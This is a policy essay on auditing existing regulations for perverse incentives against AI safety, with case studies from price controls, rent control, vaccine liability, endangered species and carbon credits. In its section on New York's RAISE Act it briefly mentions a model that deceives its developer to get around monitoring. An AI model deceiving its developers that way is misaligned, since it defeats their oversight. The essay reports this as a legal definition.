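# Auditing Existing Regulations for Incentives That Undermine AI Safety

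## What does it mean for an existing rule to undermine AI safety?

In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which does much of the US federal government's buying, released a draft contract clause called *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*. The clause would have forbidden AI systems to refuse government requests based on the vendor's own "discretionary policies". A company that blocks some uses of its model it considers dangerous would have had to lift the block for the government or lose the business, although the draft did not require the company to retrain the model.

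Auditing existing regulation is part of AI governance, the field that studies the laws, standards and institutions that shape how people build and use AI. Most people in the field work on which new rules AI needs. An audit instead checks whether any existing law rewards the conduct that the new rules are supposed to prevent. The people who wrote the older law usually had other goals, such as compensating the injured, keeping prices down or getting value for public money. Any effect on AI safety is a side effect, which is one reason it can go unnoticed.

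An existing rule is a statute, regulation, court doctrine, tax provision or standard government contract term already in force. The GSA clause was still a proposal when it appeared, so it did not meet this definition. It was open for comment until April 3, as Letson, Fuentes and colleagues (2026) explain in *GSA's Proposed AI Clause*.

A safety goal is a behaviour that AI safety policy is meant to produce in developers or users, stated so that an outsider could observe whether it happened. For example, "Before release, the developer tests whether the model gives expert help in making a pathogen, and records the result" is a safety goal, but "Developers should be responsible" is too vague to be one.

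A perverse incentive is a reward or penalty, created by a rule, that makes behaviour contrary to a stated goal more attractive. The goal must be stated first because the same document can help one goal and hurt another. The GSA draft, for example, also required vendors to report security incidents within 72 hours, which most safety advocates would welcome. It therefore makes more sense to assess each provision against a specific goal than to call a whole law good or bad for safety.

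### Backfire, offset and chilling effect

A perverse incentive is a feature of a rule, and a careful reader can often find it in the text. But people may ignore it, or other pressures may outweigh it. To know the incentive's effect, an observer has to compare what happened with what would have happened without the rule or under a different version of it.

Suppose a hazard would cause 100 accidents a year with no rule, and a new rule would reduce that to 60 if people otherwise behaved as before. If people adjust their behavior in ways that raise the number to 75, the rule prevents 25 accidents instead of 40. This partial loss of the benefit is an offset. If their adjustments raise the number to 110, the rule has backfired, because there are more accidents than there would have been without it.

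Offsets and backfires are both common in everyday life. When a town lowers the speed limit outside a school, some drivers go faster on the next stretch to make up the time. Accidents along the whole route still fall, but by less than the planners hoped, which is an offset. When a library raises its fines to get late books back, some borrowers who owe a lot stop coming and keep the books. The higher fines backfire if more books go missing than before.

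A chilling effect occurs when people give up lawful, useful activity because they fear the law may forbid or punish it. For example, a homeowner might leave the icy pavement outside his house uncleared because he has heard that anyone who clears it badly can be sued, even though local law protects people who try. Because the damage comes from fear, and the text of the law may be harmless, a clear official statement might solve the problem without a change to the law. Chilling effects can also contribute to a backfire if enough of the lost activity was limiting the harm.

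A rule does not undermine AI safety in this sense merely because it costs money. New York's new AI law makes the largest developers share the operating expenses of the office that administers it. A developer owes its share whether it tests its models thoroughly or barely at all, so the charge does not affect that choice. A fee for each dangerous capability a developer reported would create a perverse incentive, because the developer could save money by finding fewer.

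A gap, where no rule applies, is different from a perverse incentive. New York's law contains no whistleblower provisions, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine points out in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), so it neither protects nor punishes an employee who reports a danger. If she stays quiet because her employer could sue her over a confidentiality agreement, the incentive comes from contract law, which is what an auditor should examine. Filling a gap requires a new rule, while correcting a perverse incentive may require changing an existing one.

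Stanford HAI's policy brief *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) offers a similar classification for AI laws that were then only proposals. It covers disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing, and separates "regulatory mismatch", where a regime fails to reduce the risk it targets, from "value conflict", where it conflicts with other goals. Its warning that hurried proposals may "distract, fail, or backfire" applies equally to rules written without AI in mind, which have been in force longer and which companies have already adapted to.

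### Four routes from a rule to less safety

A rule can reduce safety by penalising a safety step, subsidising a risky one, moving activity to where no duty applies, or creating legal risk for those who know of a danger.

The GSA draft would have penalised a safety step, because a vendor that limited what its model would do would have lost a customer. A rule can penalise safety without looking like a punishment. According to Stanford HAI, a licensing scheme could similarly impede useful safety research, because it would most burden people with few resources.

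Subsidies work by changing relative prices. For example, a tax credit might cover the cost of training a larger model but not the cost of testing it. Testing would cost the same as before, and the company could still do as much of it as it liked, but each dollar would go further in training. A manager with a fixed budget would then have a reason to favor training over testing. A faster permit or protection from lawsuits could also serve as the subsidy.

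When a duty has a clear boundary, people can shift their activity to avoid it. Many proposals for AI law impose duties only once a trigger is met, often a set amount of computation used to train a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, object that a system's capabilities and risks increasingly also come from the software built around the model and the computing power used to run it. They would rather attach duties to the company, for example based on its yearly spending on AI research. Their main objection is that a training threshold targets the wrong thing, but it also implies that a developer just under the threshold has a reason to seek its next improvement by means that don't count towards it. This differs from a plain gap in coverage because the rule itself gives developers a reason to go where no duty applies.

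The last way a rule can undermine safety is by discouraging a company from learning about dangers. If a court or regulator would treat a record of a known danger as evidence of fault, the company may be better off not looking. Even the newer AI laws contain a trace of this incentive. The New York State Senate (2026) bill that amended the state's law gives a developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, starting when it determines that one has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so. This hardly matters for an incident that kills someone, because the developer will find out anyway. But the definition also includes a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. A developer with thin monitoring might never learn of such deception and so might never have to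 report it. New York softens the incentive by exempting these reports from public-records requests. The text shows that a developer could reason this way, but claiming that any developer does would require separate evidence.

### What the newer AI laws require

To say that an old rule works against AI safety policy, we need to know what that policy requires. The clearest statements of it are the laws that apply, or will soon apply, to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Two of the four main laws were in force at the end of November 2026.

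The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act has applied to providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Article 55 puts the heaviest duties on providers of models with "systemic risk". They must evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

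California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the state has already opened its registration portal and that its attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on November 17. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also takes effect on January 1, 2027, but its two most significant duties don't apply until 2028.

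| Law | Status, end of November 2026 | Testing and risk assessment | Incident reports | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Applies since August 2025 | Model evaluation with adversarial testing; assessment and reduction of systemic risks | Serious incidents, without undue delay | Cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Published safety framework | Within 15 days | Framework covers protection of model weights |
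| New York RAISE Act | Enacted; begins January 1, 2027 | Published framework; summaries of risk assessments at release and, for internal use, normally every three months | Within 72 hours; 24 if there is imminent danger to life | Framework covers protection of unreleased model weights |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted; begins January 1, 2027, with framework and audit from January 1, 2028 | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit | Within 72 hours; 24 if there is imminent danger to life | As in New York |

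Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, a trade-press report comparing California, New York and Illinois, is the source for California's 15-day limit. In New York and Illinois, the fuller duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

The state laws prescribe less testing than they first appear to. New York requires a large developer to write and follow a framework, but does not list tests that a model must pass. The framework must set out how the developer decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does in response, and how it handles the same risks in models it uses internally. A catastrophic risk is roughly a contribution to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Violating the framework can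 bring a civil penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. Illinois sets the same caps.

Congress could still override the state laws. No federal statute had done so as of November 29, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), but a pending bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new requirements on developers for risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. One of the bill's sponsors has since proposed letting stronger state laws stand.

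### Why check the old rules first?

Legislators mostly add duties and leave the rest of the law alone. The New York and Illinois statutes both describe their duties as cumulative with those under other law, and neither releases anyone from an older obligation. So any older rule that gave developers a reason not to look for dangers in 2026 will still give them that reason in 2027. Illinois did fix one old incentive in the same statute that created the new duties, by forbidding developers to use contracts or policies to stop employees who work on critical safety risks from reporting serious dangers to the authorities.

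If nobody fixes the older rule, companies may obey the new duty only on paper. Suppose a developer must assess its models for catastrophic risk, and a thorough assessment costs $5 million more than a token one: $300,000 for the work itself and $4.7 million for the extra legal exposure that a written record of dangers creates under the older rule. (These figures are invented.) If the state has an even chance of catching a token assessment and imposes the maximum first fine of $1 million, the expected penalty is $500,000, so the developer saves money by doing the token assessment. If the old exposure were removed and the fine stayed the same, a thorough assessment would cost only $300,000 more, and the fine would be enough to make it the less expensive choice.

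A developer may be able to avoid strong safety commitments without breaking the law. Because it can be penalized for not following its own framework, an ambitious promise creates a legal risk that a vague one does not, and a prudent lawyer would advise it to promise little. New York's statute discourages vagueness by requiring the framework to describe the developer's practice "in detail", while the Illinois text requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" each topic.

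There are decent reasons to doubt this outcome. Developers have their own motives to test, because a model that misbehaves embarrasses them and loses them customers. New York and Illinois also forbid materially false statements about how a developer follows its framework. The Illinois audit directly targets paper compliance, and the law firm Cooley (2026) reads it as part of a shift from making companies document their processes to making them show that the processes work. In the example above, an audit raises the chance of being caught but does not change the $4.7 million, and because the first fine is capped at $1 million, even certain detection would not close the difference. The developer also chooses and pays its auditor. The statute bans payment that depends on the result and financial ties between the two, but an auditor who hopes to be hired again next year still has some reason to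 be lenient.

So the claim that old incentives undermine new duties is a hypothesis. It would be wrong if developers with strong incentives against testing still tested as thoroughly as developers with none, or if the incentives were too weak to change anyone's behavior. Checking the old rules first doesn't mean repealing them first. A liability rule that discourages one kind of testing may also make a company more careful in general, and someone has to weigh the two effects.

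The new state laws will be slow to produce direct evidence. New York's first annual report on incidents is due in January 2028. The Illinois audit duty begins that same month, and the first Illinois report is due a year later. Until then, most evidence on how people respond to badly aimed rules has to come from fields with older rules.

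## When have rules caused the harm or shortage they were meant to prevent?

Price ceilings are the simplest example of a rule that can defeat its own purpose, because a limit meant to help buyers can leave them with less to buy.

### Petrol price controls in the 1970s

In 1971 the US government froze wages and prices across the economy, and it kept limits on oil and petrol prices after lifting most of the others. World oil prices jumped in 1973 and again in 1979. American filling stations could not raise their prices to match, and drivers waited in long queues. Manville (2020), in *Roads, Prices, and Shortages*, argues that the United States "inadvertently created a gasoline shortage by mispricing gasoline".

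To see where such a shortage comes from, imagine a town where drivers want less petrol as the price rises and stations find it worth supplying more. (The figures are invented.)

| Price per gallon | Gallons drivers want per day | Gallons stations supply per day |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | 120,000 | 80,000 |
| $3 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| $4 | 80,000 | 120,000 |

Without a ceiling, the price settles at $3, where the two amounts match. Suppose the government forbids any price above $2. Drivers want 120,000 gallons but stations supply only 80,000, so the town is 40,000 gallons short. Half of the shortfall is petrol that stations no longer supply, and the other half is extra demand caused by the lower price.

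If stations serve whoever comes first, drivers compete by arriving early and waiting. Drivers would buy all 80,000 gallons even at $4 each, so the queue grows until the time spent waiting is worth about $2 a gallon, which brings the total in money and time to $4. That is $1 more per gallon than drivers would have paid without the ceiling, and they get 20,000 fewer gallons.

That result depends on how stations respond. If they would have supplied 100,000 gallons at any price, drivers would save $1 a gallon in cash and lose only $1 worth of time waiting, so the full price would return to $3. Cowen and Tabarrok's economics textbook works through a similar example and points out that waiting is more wasteful than bribing the station owner, because the owner can spend a bribe but no one benefits from the time drivers lose.

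In the spring of 1980, price controls left motorists with a choice between queuing for cheap petrol and paying more elsewhere without a wait (Plausibly Exogenous, 2024, *Value of Time*). Robert Deacon and Jon Sonstelie treated that choice as a natural experiment on how much people value their time. In a later paper, *The Welfare Costs of Rationing by Waiting* (1989), they estimated that for every $100 the controls saved drivers at the pump, drivers lost about $116 competing for the cheap petrol, partly in time and partly in the trouble of buying more per visit than they otherwise would have.

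The 116 percent is an estimate for drivers as a group, so a retired man with free mornings could have gained while a plumber who charged by the hour lost heavily. The figure also leaves out some costs. *The Welfare Cost of Rationing-By-Queuing Across Markets* (Frech and Lee, 1987) estimated a separate loss from petrol going to local markets where people needed it less.

Defenders of the controls could fairly say that petrol would have been expensive in the 1970s anyway. The controls should therefore be compared with expensive petrol and no queues, which might also have been hard on poor households. The remedy was to abolish the controls, and President Reagan ended the remaining ones in January 1981. Petrol was then rationed by price, with no help for people who could not afford it.

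### San Francisco's 1994 extension of rent control

Rent control also limits prices, but landlords respond more slowly than filling stations, so its effects on supply can take years to appear. San Francisco has limited rent increases since 1979. The city originally exempted owner-occupied buildings with four units or fewer, on the theory that small "mom and pop" landlords were less driven by profit. In November 1994 voters narrowly removed the exemption.

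The change covered only buildings built in 1979 or earlier, so a small building from 1978 came under rent control and a similar one from 1982 did not. No owner or tenant in 1994 could change a building's construction date. *The Effects of Rent Control Expansion on Tenants, Landlords, and Inequality* (Diamond, McQuade and Qian, 2019) compared the two groups within the same zip codes, using people's address histories and the city's property records. The study included 25,925 newly controlled properties and 892 uncontrolled ones.

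Rent control helped many tenants stay in their homes, as voters had intended. Between five and ten years after the change, only 18 percent of tenants in uncontrolled buildings still lived at their old address. The share was 3.5 percentage points higher among tenants in controlled buildings because of rent control. Most of the people who stayed because of it would otherwise have left the city.

Landlords, however, could legally avoid rent control by selling the flats to owner-occupiers or by tearing the building down and putting up something exempt. Newly controlled buildings were 8 percentage points more likely to become condominiums or a similar form of shared ownership. By the late 2000s the number of renters in the affected buildings had fallen by 14.5 percent of the buildings' early-1990s population, relative to the uncontrolled group. The number living in units still under rent control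 had fallen by 24.6 percent.

The 14.5 percent estimate is fairly imprecise, with a standard error of 7.5 points and a 95 percent confidence interval from about zero to 29 percent. The loss of controlled units is more certain because its interval, roughly 10 to 40 percent, excludes zero.

Some of the tenants the law was meant to protect also did worse. Tenants aged 40 or over who had lived in their homes for less than four years, in neighbourhoods where house prices were rising quickly, became about 11 percentage points less likely to stay. Diamond and colleagues think landlords worked hard to get these tenants out, by evicting them or paying them to go. Tenants who took a large payment may not have minded leaving.

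The effect on rents across the city is much harder to measure. If having fewer flats raises rents everywhere, people leaving controlled and uncontrolled buildings both face the increase, so comparing the two groups can't detect it. In the working-paper version, Diamond and colleagues used a model of how people choose neighbourhoods to estimate that the lost supply had raised rents by 5.1 percent citywide. In their March 2019 draft, they leave the model to a companion paper and say only that the lost supply "likely" drove rents up. They measured the fall in rental housing, but the 5.1 percent estimate depends on the model being right.

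Whether the rule backfired depends on its goal. It mostly succeeded in keeping the tenants of 1994 in their homes, but the model implies that it made housing less affordable for renters in general. In a summary for the Cato Institute, Diamond and colleagues estimated that higher rents cost tenants $2.9 billion, with 42 percent of that borne by people who had not yet moved to the city. The residents of 1994 bore the rest but still benefited on net.

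The city has not fixed the rule, and the pre-1980 buildings were still under rent control when the study appeared. The study favors having the government insure tenants against large rent increases through subsidies or tax credits. Landlords would then have no reason to leave the rental market, but taxpayers would pay for it.

### Vaccine makers and lawsuits in the 1980s

Product liability, a court doctrine that does not regulate prices, can also lead to shortages. It lets people sue a manufacturer whose product injures them, and is meant to compensate the injured and make manufacturers careful. But a manufacturer can also avoid lawsuits by no longer selling the product.

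In the early 1980s many American parents sued the makers of the DTP vaccine, which protects children against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. Vaxopedia's *About Those Lawsuits That Almost Put Vaccine Manufacturers out of Business* (2019) quotes the vaccine expert Alan Hinman, who calculated that suits in 1984 claimed $1.3 billion, more than 20 times that year's sales at $2.80 a dose. Claims are much larger than payouts, but a company has to pay lawyers even when it wins. Several companies stopped making the vaccine.

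An Institute of Medicine committee investigated why companies were losing interest in vaccines and found several deterrents, of which it ranked liability first. Manufacturers were troubled partly because they could not tell how much they might owe. They could raise the price to cover a known cost of a few dollars, but an unknown cost might bankrupt them.

The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 created a federal programme, funded by a tax on each dose, that compensates families without a finding that the manufacturer was at fault. The manufacturer Lederle had charged as much as $11.40 a dose for DTP that year. According to the trade publication Pink Sheet, Lederle later cut its list price to $5.41, and even with the $4.56 tax the vaccine cost 13 percent less than at its peak. Lederle credited the compensation programme and the decline in lawsuits for all of its price cuts.

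Lederle benefited from the act and had a reason to praise it, so its explanation warrants some caution. Danzon and Pereira (2011), in *Vaccine Supply*, analysed exits from US vaccine markets and found support for another explanation. Starting to make a vaccine is expensive, and once several companies have done so, competition on price and quality drives out all but one or a few. Some companies would therefore have left even without lawsuits.

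Later events fit their account better than an explanation based on liability alone. The National Vaccine Advisory Committee's *Strengthening the Supply of Routinely Recommended Vaccines in the United States* describes a shortage that began in 2001, long after Congress had fixed the liability problem, and affected vaccines against 8 of 11 preventable childhood diseases. Liability probably did raise the price of DTP and encourage some companies to leave the market in the 1980s. But there was no comparison group like San Francisco's newer buildings, so we can only guess how many would have stayed without the lawsuits.

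### Cutting trees before the woodpeckers arrive

Landowners in North Carolina could escape a rule in a different way, by acting before it applied to them. The red-cockaded woodpecker nests in old pines in the American South. The Endangered Species Act makes it illegal to harm the bird, including by damaging its habitat. Under government guidelines from 1985, an owner with a colony had to protect 60 to 300 acres of pine for it. On a typical 200 acres, the lost timber was worth $30,000 to $200,000.

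An owner whose pines had not yet attracted a woodpecker could cut them freely. In a 1996 guide, the National Association of Home Builders explained that the surest way to avoid trouble was to keep land unsuitable for protected species, which it called the "scorched earth" technique.

Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, set out the owner's choice as a small piece of algebra. Let B be what the timber will earn if the owner can cut it at the best time, C the cost of cutting too early, and A the smaller income the land will bring if the government forbids cutting. Let p be the chance that woodpeckers move in and the government finds out. Cutting now earns B − C. Waiting earns B with probability 1 − p and A with probability p, or (1 − p)B + pA on average. Cutting now is therefore the better bet when

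p(B − A) > C.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the timber is worth $100,000, the land would be worth $10,000 if restricted, and the chance of restriction is 10 percent. The expected loss from waiting is then $9,000, and an owner who cares only about money will cut early if doing so costs less than that. More woodpeckers nearby mean a higher chance of restriction, so we would expect owners near colonies to cut more often and sooner.

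The study tested the prediction on 1,199 private forest plots that the US Forest Service had surveyed in the mid-1980s and again about five years later. It compared harvests with the number of known woodpecker colonies within 5, 10 and 15 miles of each plot, allowing for the age, species and value of the timber. Owners harvested 32 percent of the plots between the surveys. For a stand of 50-year-old trees, the predicted chance of harvest was 44.1 percent with no colonies within 15 miles and 50.9 percent with 171, the average for the area with the most birds. Harvest also came about three years earlier in areas with many birds than in areas with few.

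They estimate that owners cut about 5,000 to 15,000 acres of mature pine to avoid the Act. That land could have housed 25 to 76 colonies under ideal conditions. For comparison, private land in the Sandhills, the region with the most birds, held only 84 colonies in the early 1980s.

The evidence is good but less conclusive than the San Francisco evidence, because plots near woodpeckers may differ from other plots in ways the survey did not record. The effect was statistically significant at 10 and 15 miles but not at 5, perhaps because the government already forbade cutting on some of the closest plots. *Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting* (Zhang) also found that owners near woodpecker habitat were more likely to cut, and to clear-cut. But the earlier *Preemptive Habitat Destruction and the Endangered Species Act* (Michael, 1998) found this response only among timber companies, not among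 other private owners.

This evidence doesn't prove that the Act left woodpeckers with less habitat than they would have had without it. Owners who already had colonies had to leave their trees standing, and nobody knows how many would otherwise have cut them. Lueck and Michael say they can't calculate the net effect. Early cutting offset at least some of the habitat the Act protected, and it may have destroyed more than the Act saved.

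The government corrected the incentive in stages. In 1992 it drafted new guidance that roughly halved the acreage an owner had to protect, and in 1995 it introduced a programme called Safe Harbor. An owner agreed to protect the woodpeckers already on the land, and in return the government promised not to impose new restrictions if more arrived. In the algebra above, the programme brings p close to zero for any additional birds. In law generally, a safe harbour is a provision that protects people from liability or prosecution if they meet stated conditions.

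Lueck and Michael (2004) found little evidence of early cutting during the 1990s. That timing is consistent with the repair having worked, although other things may have changed too. They also looked at national forests in the Pacific Northwest, where the Act reduced timber cutting, as Congress had intended, which was the opposite of its effect on private land.

### Credits for destroying a greenhouse gas

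Unlike the woodpecker rule, which imposed a cost that owners could avoid, the Clean Development Mechanism let factories earn a reward by creating more of the pollution it was meant to reduce. The scheme, part of the 1997 climate treaty known as the Kyoto Protocol, let industrialised countries meet part of their emissions targets by buying credits from projects that cut emissions in developing countries. Each credit represented a cut of one tonne of carbon dioxide or its equivalent.

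Some of those projects were at plants that make the refrigerant HCFC-22. The process also creates a waste gas, HFC-23. Carbon Market Watch's *HFC-23 Offsets in the Context of the EU Emissions Trading Scheme* (2010) gives HFC-23 11,700 times the warming potential of carbon dioxide, so a plant could earn thousands of credits by destroying one tonne. The gas was cheap to destroy. Carbon Market Watch, which campaigned against these credits, calculated that a plant could make up to five times as much profit from the credits as from the refrigerant.

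If a plant makes an extra tonne of HFC-23 and then destroys it, this does not benefit the climate, because the gas would not have existed otherwise. But the plant can sell about 11,700 credits, and a European power company that buys them may emit that many more tonnes of carbon dioxide. The extra refrigerant also does damage when it leaks.

The scheme's designers had foreseen some of this and limited how much production could earn credits. Calel (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, notes that researchers had doubted since 2007 that these safeguards were enough. Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, tested the safeguards with data from the registered projects and found that plants produced significantly less HFC-23 in periods when they could not claim credits than in periods when they could. A plant making refrigerant only to supply its customers would have had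 no reason to vary its output this way.

The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, also pointed out that yearly production of the refrigerant at several plants matched the amount eligible for credits, although it had been lower or more variable before the credits began (EIA 2010).

The World Bank, which had invested in the credits, defended the scheme. A more serious argument is that the damage was smaller than it looks. The crediting rules were cautious in some respects, so plants also destroyed gas for which they received no credit. Enough of this uncredited destruction could have offset the false credits and left total emissions roughly unchanged. Schneider's comparison shows how plants responded to the reward, but judging the whole scheme also requires counting the uncredited gas.

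According to Carbon Market Watch (2011), the board that ran the scheme suspended the HFC-23 method in 2010 after an internal panel confirmed the loopholes, and the panel had a revised version ready by May 2011. Schneider proposed calculating credits from an ambitious benchmark for how much HFC-23 a plant should produce. A plant would then earn nothing for destroying HFC-23 it produced above the benchmark.

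### Bounties and seat belts

People often illustrate perverse incentives with the story that British officials in Delhi supposedly paid a bounty for dead cobras. Residents bred cobras to collect it, the story goes, and released them when the officials cancelled the bounty. The story may be true, but people who tell it rarely cite any record from the time, so it should not count as evidence.

A similar story about rats in Hanoi has much better support. In 1902 the French colonial government paid one cent for each rat's tail. Officials then noticed live rats without tails, which suggested that hunters were cutting off the tails and releasing the rats, which could then breed. The historian Michael G. Vann published his account, *Of Rats, Rice, and Race*, in 2003, and his later book, *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt*, reproduces 49 primary sources. The documents are good evidence of what the hunters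 did, but they don't show whether Hanoi had more rats than it would have had without the bounty, since nobody counted the rats.

Some predicted backfires never appear. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers who feel safer will drive less carefully. If he was right, seat-belt laws would save some people inside cars but kill more pedestrians and cyclists. The theory can be tested by checking whether more people outside cars die where more drivers wear belts.

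Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws*, tested whether seat belts cause riskier driving, using yearly data on belt use and road deaths from every US state. They found no significant support for that theory. Belt use reduced deaths overall, but by significantly less than the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's figure at the time. If riskier driving explained part of that gap, deaths outside the car should have risen.

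Failing to find an effect does not prove that it is zero, so it matters that the result has held up. *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson and colleagues, 2023) reproduced the original estimate that the laws reduced deaths among people in cars by 4 to 6 percent, then added 22 years of data and used newer statistical methods. According to FORRT's *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt were associated with a 5 to 9 percent reduction in the updated analysis.

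### What the documented cases have in common

In each of the five main cases, the cost or reward depended on something other than the result lawmakers wanted, and people could change that thing without producing the result.

| Rule | What lawmakers wanted | What the cost or reward depended on | The way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrol price ceiling | Affordable petrol | The cash price at the pump | Supply less |
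| San Francisco rent control | Affordable homes for renters | Renting out an older building | Sell to owner-occupiers or rebuild |
| Vaccine liability | Compensation and careful manufacturers | Selling the vaccine | Stop selling it |
| Woodpecker protection | More woodpeckers | Birds living on the land | Cut the pines first |
| HFC-23 credits | Less warming | Tonnes of gas destroyed | Make more gas to destroy |

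People could usually get around the rules legally, and doing so cost little compared with the money at stake. A pine owner who grew trees only for timber lost little by cutting them a few years early, while a colony of woodpeckers could cost him tens of thousands of dollars. The people who got around the rules also tended to know more than the authorities. A landowner knew before any official did that his trees were becoming attractive to woodpeckers, and a plant's managers knew how much waste gas they could avoid making.

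An auditor can look for most of this before a rule does damage. The text of a rule shows what triggers the cost or reward. Someone who knows the business can list the ways to meet or avoid that trigger without serving the rule's goal, and estimate roughly what each would cost and save. Spotting the problem with HFC-23 didn't require inside knowledge, since outside researchers were raising doubts four years before Schneider published his comparison.

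The size of the response is much harder to predict. Before 1994, a careful reader of the rule could have foreseen that some San Francisco landlords would convert their buildings, but not that the number of renters would fall by about 15 percent instead of 2 percent. The net effect is harder still to determine. Even with good data on 1,199 forest plots, Lueck and Michael could not say whether the woodpeckers would have been better off without the Act. Reading the rule would also have raised a false alarm about seat belts, where the feared incentive was plausible but the extra deaths did not appear.

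These cases also can't be used to estimate how often rules backfire. Economists and journalists write about them because they went wrong, and a rule that works attracts less attention. Five failures would be a bad record for ten rules but a good one for ten thousand, and we can't tell from a list of failures which is closer to the truth.

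## How can a rule be checked for unsafe incentives?

Officials usually evaluate a rule by asking whether it achieved its own goal. An auditor looking for unsafe incentives starts from a safety goal and looks for rules, mostly written for other reasons, that make it harder to reach. The procedure has seven steps:

1. State the safety goal as behaviour that an outsider could observe.
2. List the decisions where the goal is won or lost: what to train, test, record, share, release and sell.
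3. List the existing rules that change the payoff of each decision.
4. Write the incentive down.
5. Predict what an observer would see if the incentive were operating.
6. Look for those signs, and for rival explanations.
7. Compare possible repairs.

This method draws on general practice in policy evaluation, mainly from two British government manuals, the *Magenta Book* and its companion on methods, *Magenta Book Annex A* (2026), and from the European Commission's *Better regulation toolbox*. It is not established in AI governance and has no track record there.

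### From a goal to a list of rules

For step 1, the *Magenta Book* recommends "SMART" objectives, which are specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound. "The company keeps good records" doesn't meet that standard, but "When the company learns that someone misused its model, it can still look up what that person asked" does, because an outsider could count how often the company can do this.

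Step 2 adapts what evaluators call a theory of change, a description of the events that should lead from an action to its intended result. Most safety goals depend on only a few of the six decisions. Testing whether a model can help with pathogens, for example, involves the decisions to test and to record, and then the decision whether to release the model if the tests find something. Working from decisions also helps the auditor find laws that never mention AI. A search of statutes for "artificial intelligence" would miss the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a 2016 privacy law which affects how long AI companies keep their records.

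In step 3 the auditor asks, for each decision, what the person making it stands to gain or lose under the law. That person often knows the answer better than any outsider, so it helps to ask them who has to approve the decision and what worries the approvers. The list should include rules that encourage the safety step as well as those that discourage it, or the check will exaggerate the problem. Step 3 applies to existing laws an idea that EU officials already use for new policies. According to the CrossGov Handbook's *Better regulation guidelines and toolbox*, they assess a proposal's effects on the EU's other policy objectives and use coherence as one of five criteria for comparing options.

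The list can get very long, so an auditor can start with the rules that put the most money at stake for the most dangerous activities. This follows the *Magenta Book*'s advice to match the effort of an evaluation to the policy's cost, risk and uncertainty.

### Writing the incentive as an inequality

Step 4 comes from ordinary economics. A company that cares only about money takes a safety step when

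r + m > c + p.

Here r is the expected liability, including fines and damages, that the step saves the company, and m is what the company gains in the market, for example from customers who prefer a safer product. The direct cost of the step is c, and p is the penalty that an existing rule adds. The auditor looks for rules that add p or lower r or m.

In the earlier invented example of a developer choosing between a token and a thorough risk assessment, c was $300,000, p was $4.7 million, and r, the expected fine for a token assessment, was $500,000. With no market gain, the developer is better off financially with the thorough assessment only if p is removed.

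A penalty changes a company's decision only when the step would be worth taking without the rule but not with it, which means that the gain, r + m, lies between c and c + p. Suppose c is $300,000 and p is $200,000. A company that would gain $250,000 would not take the step even without the rule, and one that would gain $900,000 will take it despite the rule. The penalty deters only companies that would gain between $300,000 and $500,000. A real penalty that an auditor finds in a law can therefore change hardly any company's decision.

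Rules that lower r or m are easier to overlook because they impose no penalty. If a law protected developers from lawsuits whether or not they had tested their models, testing would no longer reduce their liability, and r would fall. If a purchasing rule required government buyers to choose the lowest bid, a developer could not earn more from them by offering a safer model, and m would fall. Either change could stop a company from testing even if p were zero.

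The inequality leaves a lot out. Managers rarely know these figures, and some would test for dangers at a loss because they think it is right. The inequality also treats testing as a yes-or-no choice, though it comes in degrees. A single body of law can affect both sides of the inequality, since a test may prevent an accident but also leave a record that helps someone sue. Even so, writing the terms down forces the auditor to say which one a rule changes and roughly by how much.

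### The law and lawyers' reading of it

A company acts on its own estimate of the chance of a penalty, which can be much higher than the true chance. Suppose a safety step would bring in $500,000 more than it costs, before any penalty. The company's lawyer thinks the step has a 10 percent chance of leading to a $20 million fine, so the expected penalty is $2 million and the company skips the step. If the true chance is 1 percent, the expected penalty is $200,000 and the step is worth taking.

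A clear statement from the regulator could fix this chilling effect without repealing the rule, so people would keep whatever protection it gives them. If the law does forbid the step, a statement won't help, and legislators have to change the law or accept the loss.

Lawyers have reasons to be cautious. A lawyer who approves a step that later draws a fine may lose her job, but nobody is likely to blame her for a danger that went unnoticed because she advised against a test. Vague laws make this worse, because she can't point to a sentence that settles whether the step is legal. To tell whether the problem is the lawyers' caution or the law's vagueness, an auditor should read the law, the regulator's guidance and its past penalties before asking company lawyers what they think the law requires. If the lawyers disagree, the law itself may be unclear. Guidance would then help less, because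 a court could still reject the regulator's view.

### Predicting what an observer would see

An incentive that looks strong on paper may have no effect, as the seat-belt studies showed. Before looking at any evidence, the auditor should therefore write down what they would expect to see if the incentive were operating and if it were not. The *Magenta Book* recommends documenting an evaluation's design in advance for transparency. It also recommends exploring the "negative programme theory", meaning all the reasons a policy might not work as planned. An auditor can likewise list reasons companies might ignore the suspected incentive.

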